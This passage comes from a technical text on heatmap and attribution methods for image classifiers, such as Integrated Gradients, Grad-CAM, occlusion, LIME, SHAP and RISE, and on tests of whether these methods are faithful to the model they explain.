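The axioms determine a unique method only with further assumptions. Other paths from baseline to image also satisfy completeness and implementation invariance. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike, but averages over several paths can do so too. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line the first pixel is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole score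 of 1. If we change one pixel at a time and average over the two possible orders, each pixel gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly concludes that several sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, but that each of the later uniqueness proofs fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

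### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), starts from the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations, called a feature map. Grad-CAM uses the last such layer because its units respond to complex features such as object parts, while its feature maps still record where those features are.

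For a category with score y, the method averages the gradient over all Z positions of feature map Aᵏ and uses the result as that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two feature maps have two positions each. The first has activations (3, 0) and a weight of 1, and the second has activations (0, 2) and a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum is (3, −1), and the ReLU turns it into (3, 0). Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Because the ReLU keeps only evidence for the category, the heatmap cannot show that something at the second position counted against the category.

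Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each feature map and pass the averages directly to a linear classifier. In those networks the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging it loses nothing, and the two methods give the same map apart from scale and Grad-CAM's final ReLU. In other networks, averaging can lose a lot of information about how a feature's effect varies across the image. For example, if a feature map has activations (2, 2) and gradients (1, −1), the feature is evidence for the category on the left and against it on the right, but the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM leaves the feature out.

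Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a Clever Hans strategy. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but scored only 82% on a separate test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per category the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The improvement supports the diagnosis, although counting the men and women in the training images could have raised the same suspicion.

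Another experiment shows how easily people can read too much into a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat correctly, which they present as robustness. But the network now gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" doesn't show this, because it is scaled to its own maximum, and it doesn't explain why the network answered "airliner".

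### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct approach is to hide part of the image and measure how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicted the correct breed for most positions of the square, but predicted "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, covering the wheel reduced the probability most, even though the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork.

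Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If a network returns the larger of two pixel values and both are 1, hiding either pixel leaves the score at 1, so the heatmap is (0, 0). Similarly, hiding one of two dogs in a photograph may not affect the score for "dog". To detect such evidence, a method has to hide several regions at once.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing a payout among cooperating players, do this systematically. If f(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, and there are n regions, the value of region i is

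φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The formula averages the effect of revealing region i over all the orders in which the regions can be revealed. For the two equally bright pixels, it gives ½ each.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear model instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For an image, it proceeds as follows:

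1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels hidden, and run the network on all of them.
3. Write each copy as a list z, with zᵢ = 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
4. Fit g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to the scores, with more weight on copies that are close to the original photograph.

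The φᵢ are the explanation, and LIME usually keeps only a few of them. According to Gomez and Mouchère, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the same linear form but sets the φᵢ to the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, showed that only these values guarantee certain properties. One is consistency, which means that a region's value does not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before.

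RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) doesn't fit a model at all. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, take a grid of seven by seven cells, keep each cell with a probability of ½, enlarge the grid smoothly to cover the photograph, and shift it by a random amount. They multiply the photograph by this mask and record the score. A pixel's importance is its average score over N such masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

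importance(p) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. The large, soft-edged cells avoid the erratic scores that can result from switching single pixels on and off. In one photograph of several sheep, RISE showed that the evidence for the wrong label "cow" came from the only black sheep.

We can compare the four methods on the small network. With hidden pixels set to black, its score for the image (1, 2) is 5 with both pixels visible, 5 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 0 with neither.

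| Method | How it combines the four scores | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Full score minus the score with that pixel hidden | (3, 0) |
| SHAP | Average effect of revealing the pixel, over both orders | (4, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | Slopes of the best-fitting linear model | (4, 1) |
| RISE | Average score while the pixel is visible | (5, 3.5) |

LIME's linear model is off by 0.5 on all four images, because no linear model can fit the interaction between the pixels. If we give the images closest to the original nearly all the weight, LIME's slopes approach (3, 0), the same as occlusion. Only the differences between RISE's values are informative, because the values are not shares of the score.

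### What to put in place of a hidden pixel

A network needs a value for every pixel, so nobody can simply remove one. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE all need a replacement, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline. In the one-pixel example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the attribution from 1 to 0, because the score is the same at both ends of the path. The choice also matters in the small network, if brightness runs from 0 to 3:

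| Baseline or replacement | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | (5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Grey, 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| White, 3 | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) |

The first pixel supports the category when we compare it with black, has no effect when we compare it with an equally bright grey, and counts heavily against the category when we compare it with white. All three statements are true of the network.

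Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, and usually choose a black image. With a black baseline, black pixels never get any attribution, just as pixels coded as zero get no relevance under most of LRP's rules. An image of random noise also has no recognisable content and would avoid this problem, although they warn that it may show edges less cleanly.

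Replacing part of an image can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a model may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring a small area, by contrast, often has little effect because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods, including occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the results. For removal, the paper favours averaging the model's predictions over likely values of the hidden pixels, given the visible ones. It argues that only this approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

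However, replacing hidden pixels with likely values can give credit to pixels the model ignores. Suppose a model's score is x₁, and in the data the two pixels are either both black (0, 0) or both white (1, 1), equally often. For the image (1, 1), replacing hidden pixels with black gives Shapley values of (1, 0), which correctly shows that the model ignores the second pixel. Replacing them with likely values gives (0.25, 0.25). The second pixel now gets credit because it reveals the first, and therefore the score, even though the model never uses it. The weights and the corrected pattern differed in the same way in the example of the lamp and the wall.

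LIME's results also depend on how it divides the photograph. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several ways of forming superpixels on images from malaria diagnosis, and the areas LIME marked as relevant changed with the method.

### Access, cost and resolution

Customers of an online classifier that returns only scores cannot compute gradients directly, but they can hide parts of an image and see how the scores change. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly list LIME as model-agnostic and gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and CAM as model-specific. Customers could in principle estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time, but this would take over 150,000 runs of the classifier for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

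| Method | Access | Runs for one heatmap | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Gradients | 1, forward and backward | Single pixels |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 | Single pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations | 1, with a partial backward pass | 14 by 14 on the network VGG-16 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | Outputs | 441 | 21 by 21 overlapping positions |
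| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 or more | Superpixels |
| RISE | Outputs | 4,000 to 8,000 | Smoothed 7-by-7 grid |
| SHAP, exact | Outputs | 2ⁿ for n regions | The chosen regions |

The figures for occlusion, LIME and RISE use Petsiuk and colleagues' settings for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Sources disagree about how many samples LIME should use. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000, following its published code, while Gomez and Mouchère say that its inventors used 15,000. *Why Should I Trust You?* leaves the right number open.

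Computing exact Shapley values is practical only when the image is divided into a few regions. Even a seven-by-seven grid has more than 500 trillion possible masks, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample, as RISE does with its averages, and sampling adds noise. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of RISE's maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, describes the maps as smooth and "noise-free".

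### A face with smiling lips and crying eyes

In *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar compare Grad-CAM with occlusion on a face that seems to show two emotions at once, with smiling lips and crying eyes. A useful explanation should presumably point to different parts of the face for different emotions. They judged that occlusion picked out the relevant features for each emotion and Grad-CAM did not. When they applied Grad-CAM to three networks trained for different face tasks, it mostly highlighted the centre of the face, whatever the identity, expression or pose.

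Grad-CAM's averaging may partly explain this failure. Faces in these datasets tend to have the eyes and mouth in roughly the same places, so a network can respond differently to the same feature depending on its position, and the average gradient hides these differences. A coarse grid also makes it hard to separate nearby features. John and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to how faces differ from the everyday objects for which researchers designed most of these methods.

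However, their verdict is about how plausible the explanations look. People expect a smile to count towards happiness, but a network might have relied on the cheeks. Occlusion has the advantage of measuring how the network's output changes, such as a drop in the score for an emotion when a square covers the eyes. But the score might drop because the square resembles sunglasses, rather than because the eyes are hidden.

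Grad-CAM and occlusion often disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the two methods give very similar maps, but across 2,510 photographs the average rank correlation between them was only 0.254, where 1 means that they rank all regions identically. Three earlier methods had even lower correlations with occlusion, between 0.168 and 0.220, so Selvaraju and colleagues considered Grad-CAM more faithful. Even so, Grad-CAM agrees too weakly with occlusion to replace it.

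### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. For an image, the explanation is a second image. Suppose the small network assigns a category only if its score is above 4. The image (1, 2) scores 5, and the nearest image that is not assigned the category is (0.8, 2), which scores exactly 4. This second image shows that the network would not have assigned the category if the first pixel had been slightly darker.

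For a deep network, the smallest change is often useless as an explanation. The altered photograph that became an "airliner" looked the same as the original, so a person would learn nothing from comparing them. Researchers therefore look for the smallest realistic change, typically with a second network trained to produce plausible images. A counterfactual for the doctor and nurse classifier might then show the same person with different hair. This is more specific than a heatmap that marks the head, because it shows what about the head matters. But the second network limits which changes are possible. If it tends to produce longer hair and make-up together, the user can't tell which of them changed the answer.

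Selvaraju and colleagues also use the word "counterfactual" for a variant of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients. It highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a category, such as the dog when the category is "cat". The result is still a heatmap, which marks where a change would raise that confidence but doesn't show the changed image.

### Vision transformers and models that produce text

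Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and methods that need only the model's outputs work on a vision transformer without modification. Grad-CAM needs some adjustment because a transformer has no convolutional feature maps. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14-by-14 grid of vectors, and each vector entry, taken across the grid, can serve as a feature map. However, many vision transformers classify from one additional vector, the class token. The patch vectors that leave the last layer then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. Even there, attention has already mixed information from different patches, so a bright cell in the heatmap may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the photograph.

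A map of attention weights takes less computation because it needs no backward pass. Gomez and Mouchère describe a version that shows how much the class token attends to each patch in the last layer.

A transformer can process a shorter list of patches, so users can hide parts of an image by leaving patches out. This way, they don't have to choose a colour to paint over them. A network trained only on complete photographs may still respond oddly to the gaps.

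For a model that answers questions or writes captions, the score to explain is usually the probability of one word or answer. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a model naming the colour of a fire hydrant. The heatmap for "red" marked the hydrant's lower part, the one for "yellow" marked its cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered all of it. They also compared heatmaps with records of where people looked when answering 1,374 questions about images, and found a rank correlation of 0.136. This correlation is weak but better than chance, and a model doesn't have to use the same regions as people.

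Those experiments used convolutional networks, but the same approach works for current vision-language models, as does LRP in the 2026 work on hallucinations from the previous section. If a provider returns only outputs, users are limited to hiding parts of the image. This takes thousands of runs, which is expensive with a large model, and requires the probabilities of words, not just the finished text.

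The probability of a word in a caption also depends on the words before it. Petsiuk and colleagues explain each word by masking the image while keeping the earlier words fixed. In the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", "carriage" may be fairly likely after "A horse and", whatever the photograph shows. The heatmap for "carriage" can account only for the part of its probability that depends on the image.

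## Tests of whether heatmaps reflect the model

No one knows the correct pixel scores for a deep network, so researchers test a heatmap indirectly, by checking whether it meets conditions that a faithful heatmap ought to meet. Four conditions are common. The heatmap should change when the network does, predict how the network's output changes when pixels are removed, find the evidence in images built to contain known evidence, and help people understand the model. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

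### Replacing learned weights with random ones

If a heatmap shows what a network learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. That network can only guess on new images, so a method that produces the same heatmaps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to those labels.

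Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps hardly changed when the weights did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Edges outline objects, so a person who sees a bird's outline in the heatmap will probably find it a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

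For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values when comparing maps. Suppose an image has pixel values (0, 1, 3), the trained network's gradient is (2, 1, 2), and the randomised network's gradient is (1, −2, −1). Gradient times input gives (0, 1, 6) before randomisation and (0, −2, −3) afterwards. The two maps rank the pixels in the same order if we ignore the signs, because the image dominates the product, but in the opposite order if we keep them. Similarly, on Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, while the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

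A later replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that randomising the model's weights changed the heatmaps from every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified.

### Why some backward rules ignore the last layers

Some of LRP's rules have the same problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that when a rule passes back only positive relevance, the result gradually stops depending on which category is being explained.

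Suppose a network has two units in every layer, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in the layer below. We start with all the relevance on the first unit to explain "cat", and all of it on the second to explain "dog".

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
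| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers the two explanations are nearly identical, because each layer only mixes positive amounts, which evens out differences. The backward pass multiplies matrices that have no negative entries, and under fairly mild conditions such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. Multiplying any vector v by C gives c(γᵀv), which always points in the direction of c. The last layers of the network, which decide between cat and dog, then affect only the overall scale of the heatmap's values, and software usually removes that by rescaling.

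Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images per network by comparing the heatmap for the correct category with the heatmap for a random one. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical pictures. The similarity was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The affected methods included deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation, and LRP with either the positive-only rule or the common setting α = 2, β = 1. LRP's basic rule was not affected, because it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, was not affected either. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT was affected too.

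Many LRP users apply the basic rule near the output and, closer to the input, a rule that gives more weight to positive contributions. On VGG-16, this combination made the heatmaps respond to the last layers, but mostly by strengthening or weakening whole regions, while the fine detail stayed the same. It did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The bug kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. The original claim that these maps don't depend on any of the network's layers was therefore too strong, though it holds for the later layers.

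Few people noticed that the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are the same because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, most benchmark photographs contain one object. It is also easy to blame an odd heatmap on the network rather than the explanation method.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps are useful as pictures of the input information that the network uses, although they do not divide a score among the pixels. In one example, a network misclassifies a pair of sunglasses. The maps for successive layers show that the typical features of sunglasses remain prominent throughout, but that the network also emphasises untypical ones, such as a conspicuous button.

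### A pass or a fail, but not a ranking

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended the methods that had done badly on these checks. Most of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but others can check their objections.

The first concerns SSIM. For two heatmaps A and B, one of its factors is

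(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A "method" that ignored the network and drew new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which helps to explain why gradient maps do so well on this test.

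The second objection is that randomising the weights near the output does not remove the influence of the layers below. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no change above them can make the grass matter, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose ten strong units and ten weak ones feed into a unit with random weights, and each strong activation is at least ten times as large as any weak one. When the strong units' contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak units' contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

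In some networks, skip connections also bypass the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 categories remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network still behaved much as before, so a faithful heatmap should have looked much the same.

They conclude that randomisation can show whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but that it cannot rank two methods that both pass. This seems right. However, it does not excuse the rules that give "cat" and "dog" the same heatmap. That comparison involves no random weights, and the two scores come from different parts of the last layer, so neither objection applies to it. (SSIM can reward noise in this comparison as well, but noise would not explain why other methods' maps are identical.)

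Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a method passes the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new type of vision transformer, finds low similarity after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and noise would also have produced it.

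### Deleting and inserting pixels

The pixel-flipping study of LRP removed pixels in order of relevance and measured how the model's score fell. RISE used two versions of this test. A deletion curve records the score as pixels are removed, most important first, so a good heatmap should produce a low curve. An insertion curve records the score as pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a good heatmap should produce a curve that rises early. The average height of each curve summarises the result.

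The small network from the LRP section gives the image (1, 2) a score of 5. The score is still 5 when only the first pixel is visible, but it drops to 2 when only the second is visible and to 0 when neither is.

| Pixel ranked first | Deletion scores | Average | Insertion scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5, 2, 0 | 2.33 | 0, 5, 5 | 3.33 |
| Second pixel | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.33 |

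Both curves are better when the heatmap ranks the first pixel highest. But an accurate heatmap can still produce a poor curve. If a network outputs the maximum of two pixel values and both are 1, the deletion scores are 1, 1 and 0 whichever pixel is deleted first, so no heatmap can produce a better curve.

Deletion and randomisation tests can give opposite results for the same method. Binder and colleagues tested heatmaps for three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions in each heatmap with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed gradient maps, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which had all done better in randomisation tests.

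One possible explanation is that gradients are noisy. Another is that the tests measure different things. Networks usually rely on the object in the photograph, so a map that outlines the object will often produce a good deletion curve, even if the method found the outline without using the last layers.

Deletion tests share the main weakness of pixel flipping, which is that the score may fall because the altered photograph looks strange. Binder and colleagues used blur because it keeps the colours of the original and looks less out of place than random values. They accept that the blurred images are still partly implausible and that a different replacement would give different results.

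Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They removed the pixels that a method rated highest from all the images, trained a new network on the altered images so that it would be used to the gaps, and measured how much less accurate it was than the original. According to Sixt and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on this test than choosing pixels at random.

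But ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. In the signal lamp example, the classifier used the lamp and the wall and ignored a reflection of the lamp. If we deleted the lamp's pixel and retrained, the new classifier would use the reflection and might lose little accuracy. ROAR would then suggest that the lamp hardly mattered, although the original classifier could not work without it.

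There is also a limit to how well any heatmap can do. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define the insertion error for a set S of pixels as the gap between the change in score when those pixels appear and the sum of their individual attributions αᵢ:

error(S) = |f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ αᵢ|, summing over the pixels in S

A model that multiplies two pixels, both equal to 1, outputs 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. If a heatmap gives the pixels scores of α₁ and α₂, the errors for the first pixel, the second and the pair are |α₁|, |α₂| and |1 − α₁ − α₂|. These errors add up to at least 1 for any choice of scores. If we instead give a single score of 1 to the pair as a group, every error is 0.

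You and colleagues proved lower bounds of this kind for larger products of features, and found that the smallest possible total error appears to grow exponentially with the number of features. They attribute the error to correlation between features, but their proof concerns features that act jointly in the model, which need not be correlated. As a remedy, they propose a model that classifies several groups of image patches separately and adds up the weighted results, so that the group scores are part of the computation.

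For comparison, a vision transformer also classified photographs using only the 20% of patches that LIME rated highest. Its error rate rose from 9.7% to 32.7%. Some of that increase is probably due to the missing surroundings, a known problem with hiding parts of an image.

### Images in which the evidence is known

A simple test treats an outline of the object in each photograph as the correct answer and measures how much of the heatmap falls inside it. This rewards heatmaps that look plausible, whether or not they reflect the model. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will mark the water and score poorly.

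Synthetic images give researchers more control. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a collection of computer-generated birds with removable parts, such as beaks and wings. Researchers can draw the same bird without its beak and measure how the classifier's score changes, so they can check heatmaps against the model's behaviour and not just the picture's contents. A bird without a beak is also a more natural image than a bird with a grey square over its face. The method shares a weakness with occlusion. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing only one of them does not change the score.

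In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built datasets in which they chose the features that determine the answer. In one, the answer is x₁ · sin(x₂), and a third feature is irrelevant. They compared a method's attributions with the true importance using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If only the first feature matters, attributions of (0.8, 0.6, 0) score 0.8.

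Tan and colleagues also trained a network to classify shapes, then added a misleading cue, a bright pixel in the top left corner of every test image from one category. Several methods shifted their attributions towards this pixel, and they report that LIME and SHAP were particularly vulnerable. They call this explanatory inversion, meaning that the method justifies the output instead of tracing how the input led to it.

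The experiment doesn't show that the heatmaps were wrong, because a network trained only on images with dark corners could not learn to ignore bright ones. If a pixel is black in every training image, a linear classifier's weight for it stays at its random starting value, since changing the weight has no effect on the training errors. If that value is 0.5, a corner pixel with a brightness of 2 adds 1 to the score, and a faithful heatmap should show that contribution. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so they will respond to a bright dot in the corner too. To tell whether the heatmaps were wrong, one would have to measure how much the pixel changed the output.

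One of their measures has a similar flaw. It penalises a method if its attributions change in step with the model's output, but for a linear classifier they should change this way. For example, brightening a pixel with a weight of 2 by one unit raises both its contribution and the score by 2. The exact explanation would therefore get the worst possible mark. Their proposed correction reduced the overall inversion score by only 1.8% on average on the synthetic data, so this work is weak grounds for preferring one heatmap method to another.

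### Asking people to use the heatmaps

The tests described so far need no human participants, but people are supposed to learn something from a heatmap. Researchers can measure this in a user study by showing participants an explanation and asking them to predict the model's answer or judge whether it is correct. To show that the explanation helped, participants have to do better than chance or a control group without it.

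*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether nearly 1,000 participants could use four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, to judge whether a model's answers were right. The explanations made people trust the model even when it was wrong, and did not differ enough between right and wrong answers for people to tell them apart. A doctor who used such a heatmap to catch a system's mistakes might instead become more confident in its wrong answers.

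*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports user tests in which heatmaps from attribution methods were enough to reveal a bias in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. This fits the examples in earlier sections. The classifier that confused doctors with nurses relied on faces and hair, which a coloured patch over the face shows well, but a patch over the fur reveals almost nothing when a network separates two similar dog breeds by the texture of their fur.

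Fel considers two explanations for the poor results. The first is that heatmaps may give too little information, because they show where the evidence is but not what the network found there. To address this, he developed a method that automatically extracts the concepts a network uses and estimates how important each one is. The second is that networks may reason so differently from people that people can't make sense of even a good heatmap. To address this, he trained networks to match human explanations as well as to give correct answers, and their accuracy improved.

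User studies cannot replace the other tests, because a faithful heatmap may be too hard to read for people to succeed at the task, while an unfaithful one may still help them if it happens to highlight the right object.

### When a heatmap is no better than guessing

Users often want to know how the model's output would change if the image were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably show this.

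The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for a baseline, or its average score over several baselines. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would have had if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

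A single pixel shows how the proof works. Consider two networks:

f(x) = x/2

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The networks f and g both return 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a pixel of brightness 2. With a black baseline, any complete method gives the brighter pixel an attribution of 1 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the attribution which network they had. But brightening that pixel slightly raises f and lowers g, because g rises to 2 at a brightness of 1 and then falls.

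Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every attribution and any two local behaviours, provided the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.

Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. Any decision rule has two success rates, its worst case among the models where the answer is "raises" and its worst case among those where it is "lowers". Always answering "raises" gives 100% and 0%, and tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. Both pairs add up to 100%. By the theorem, no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a higher total, which is the exact meaning of "no better than guessing" here.

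This result concerns what heatmaps can guarantee. The heatmaps of networks people train may still be useful, since training might never produce anything like g. The attribution is also correct, because both networks score 1 more for this pixel than for a black one, but it would be a mistake to treat that fact as a prediction about small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which consisted of small images. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output depended on that feature more than on most others. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

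The image result is less damaging to heatmaps than it sounds. The experiment tested ten randomly chosen pixels per image, but one pixel seldom affects a classifier much, and people read heatmaps by region. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, so regions offer no guarantee either, but the experiment did not test how badly heatmaps do on regions in practice.

Several things remain possible. For a linear model all these methods recover the behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change the gradient gives the right answer, as it does for f and g, where it is ½ and −1. And for larger changes the user can simply try them. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that sets a pixel to n random values and reports a dependence if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of brightness, and the values lie within δ of the original, the test detects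 a real dependence with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 tries are enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect. The test never gives a false positive, because a pixel with no effect never changes the output. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs to reach 90%. This is a few times as many as RISE needs for a whole heatmap, but the user gets an answer to one precise question, such as whether a diagnosis depends on a hospital's watermark.

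*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-verified proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking leaves no pair undecided. Suppose two pixels are always equally bright in the training data. One training run may produce a network that uses the first, and another an equally accurate network that uses the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it isn't stable. The paper covers decision trees and a type of linear model, not image networks, but neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so the same conflict is likely to arise. The conflict matters most to someone who wants to learn about the data, for example which part of a scan reveals a disease. Someone who wants to explain one network can accept that retraining it would give a different heatmap.

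## Spectral relevance analysis: grouping heatmaps to find a model's strategies

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps, so a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used it to look for Clever Hans strategies in two image classifiers.

Checking a few heatmaps by eye is an unreliable way to find such strategies, because the heatmaps of images without the misleading cue may look sensible. If a cue appears in 20% of a category's images, there is about an 11% chance that a random sample of ten will include none of them, and if it appears in only 1%, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of a hundred will include none.

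### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy usually examines one category at a time, in five steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Build a graph that links similar heatmaps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix defined below, and read the number of groups from the gaps between them.
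5. Assign each heatmap to a group and inspect the groups.

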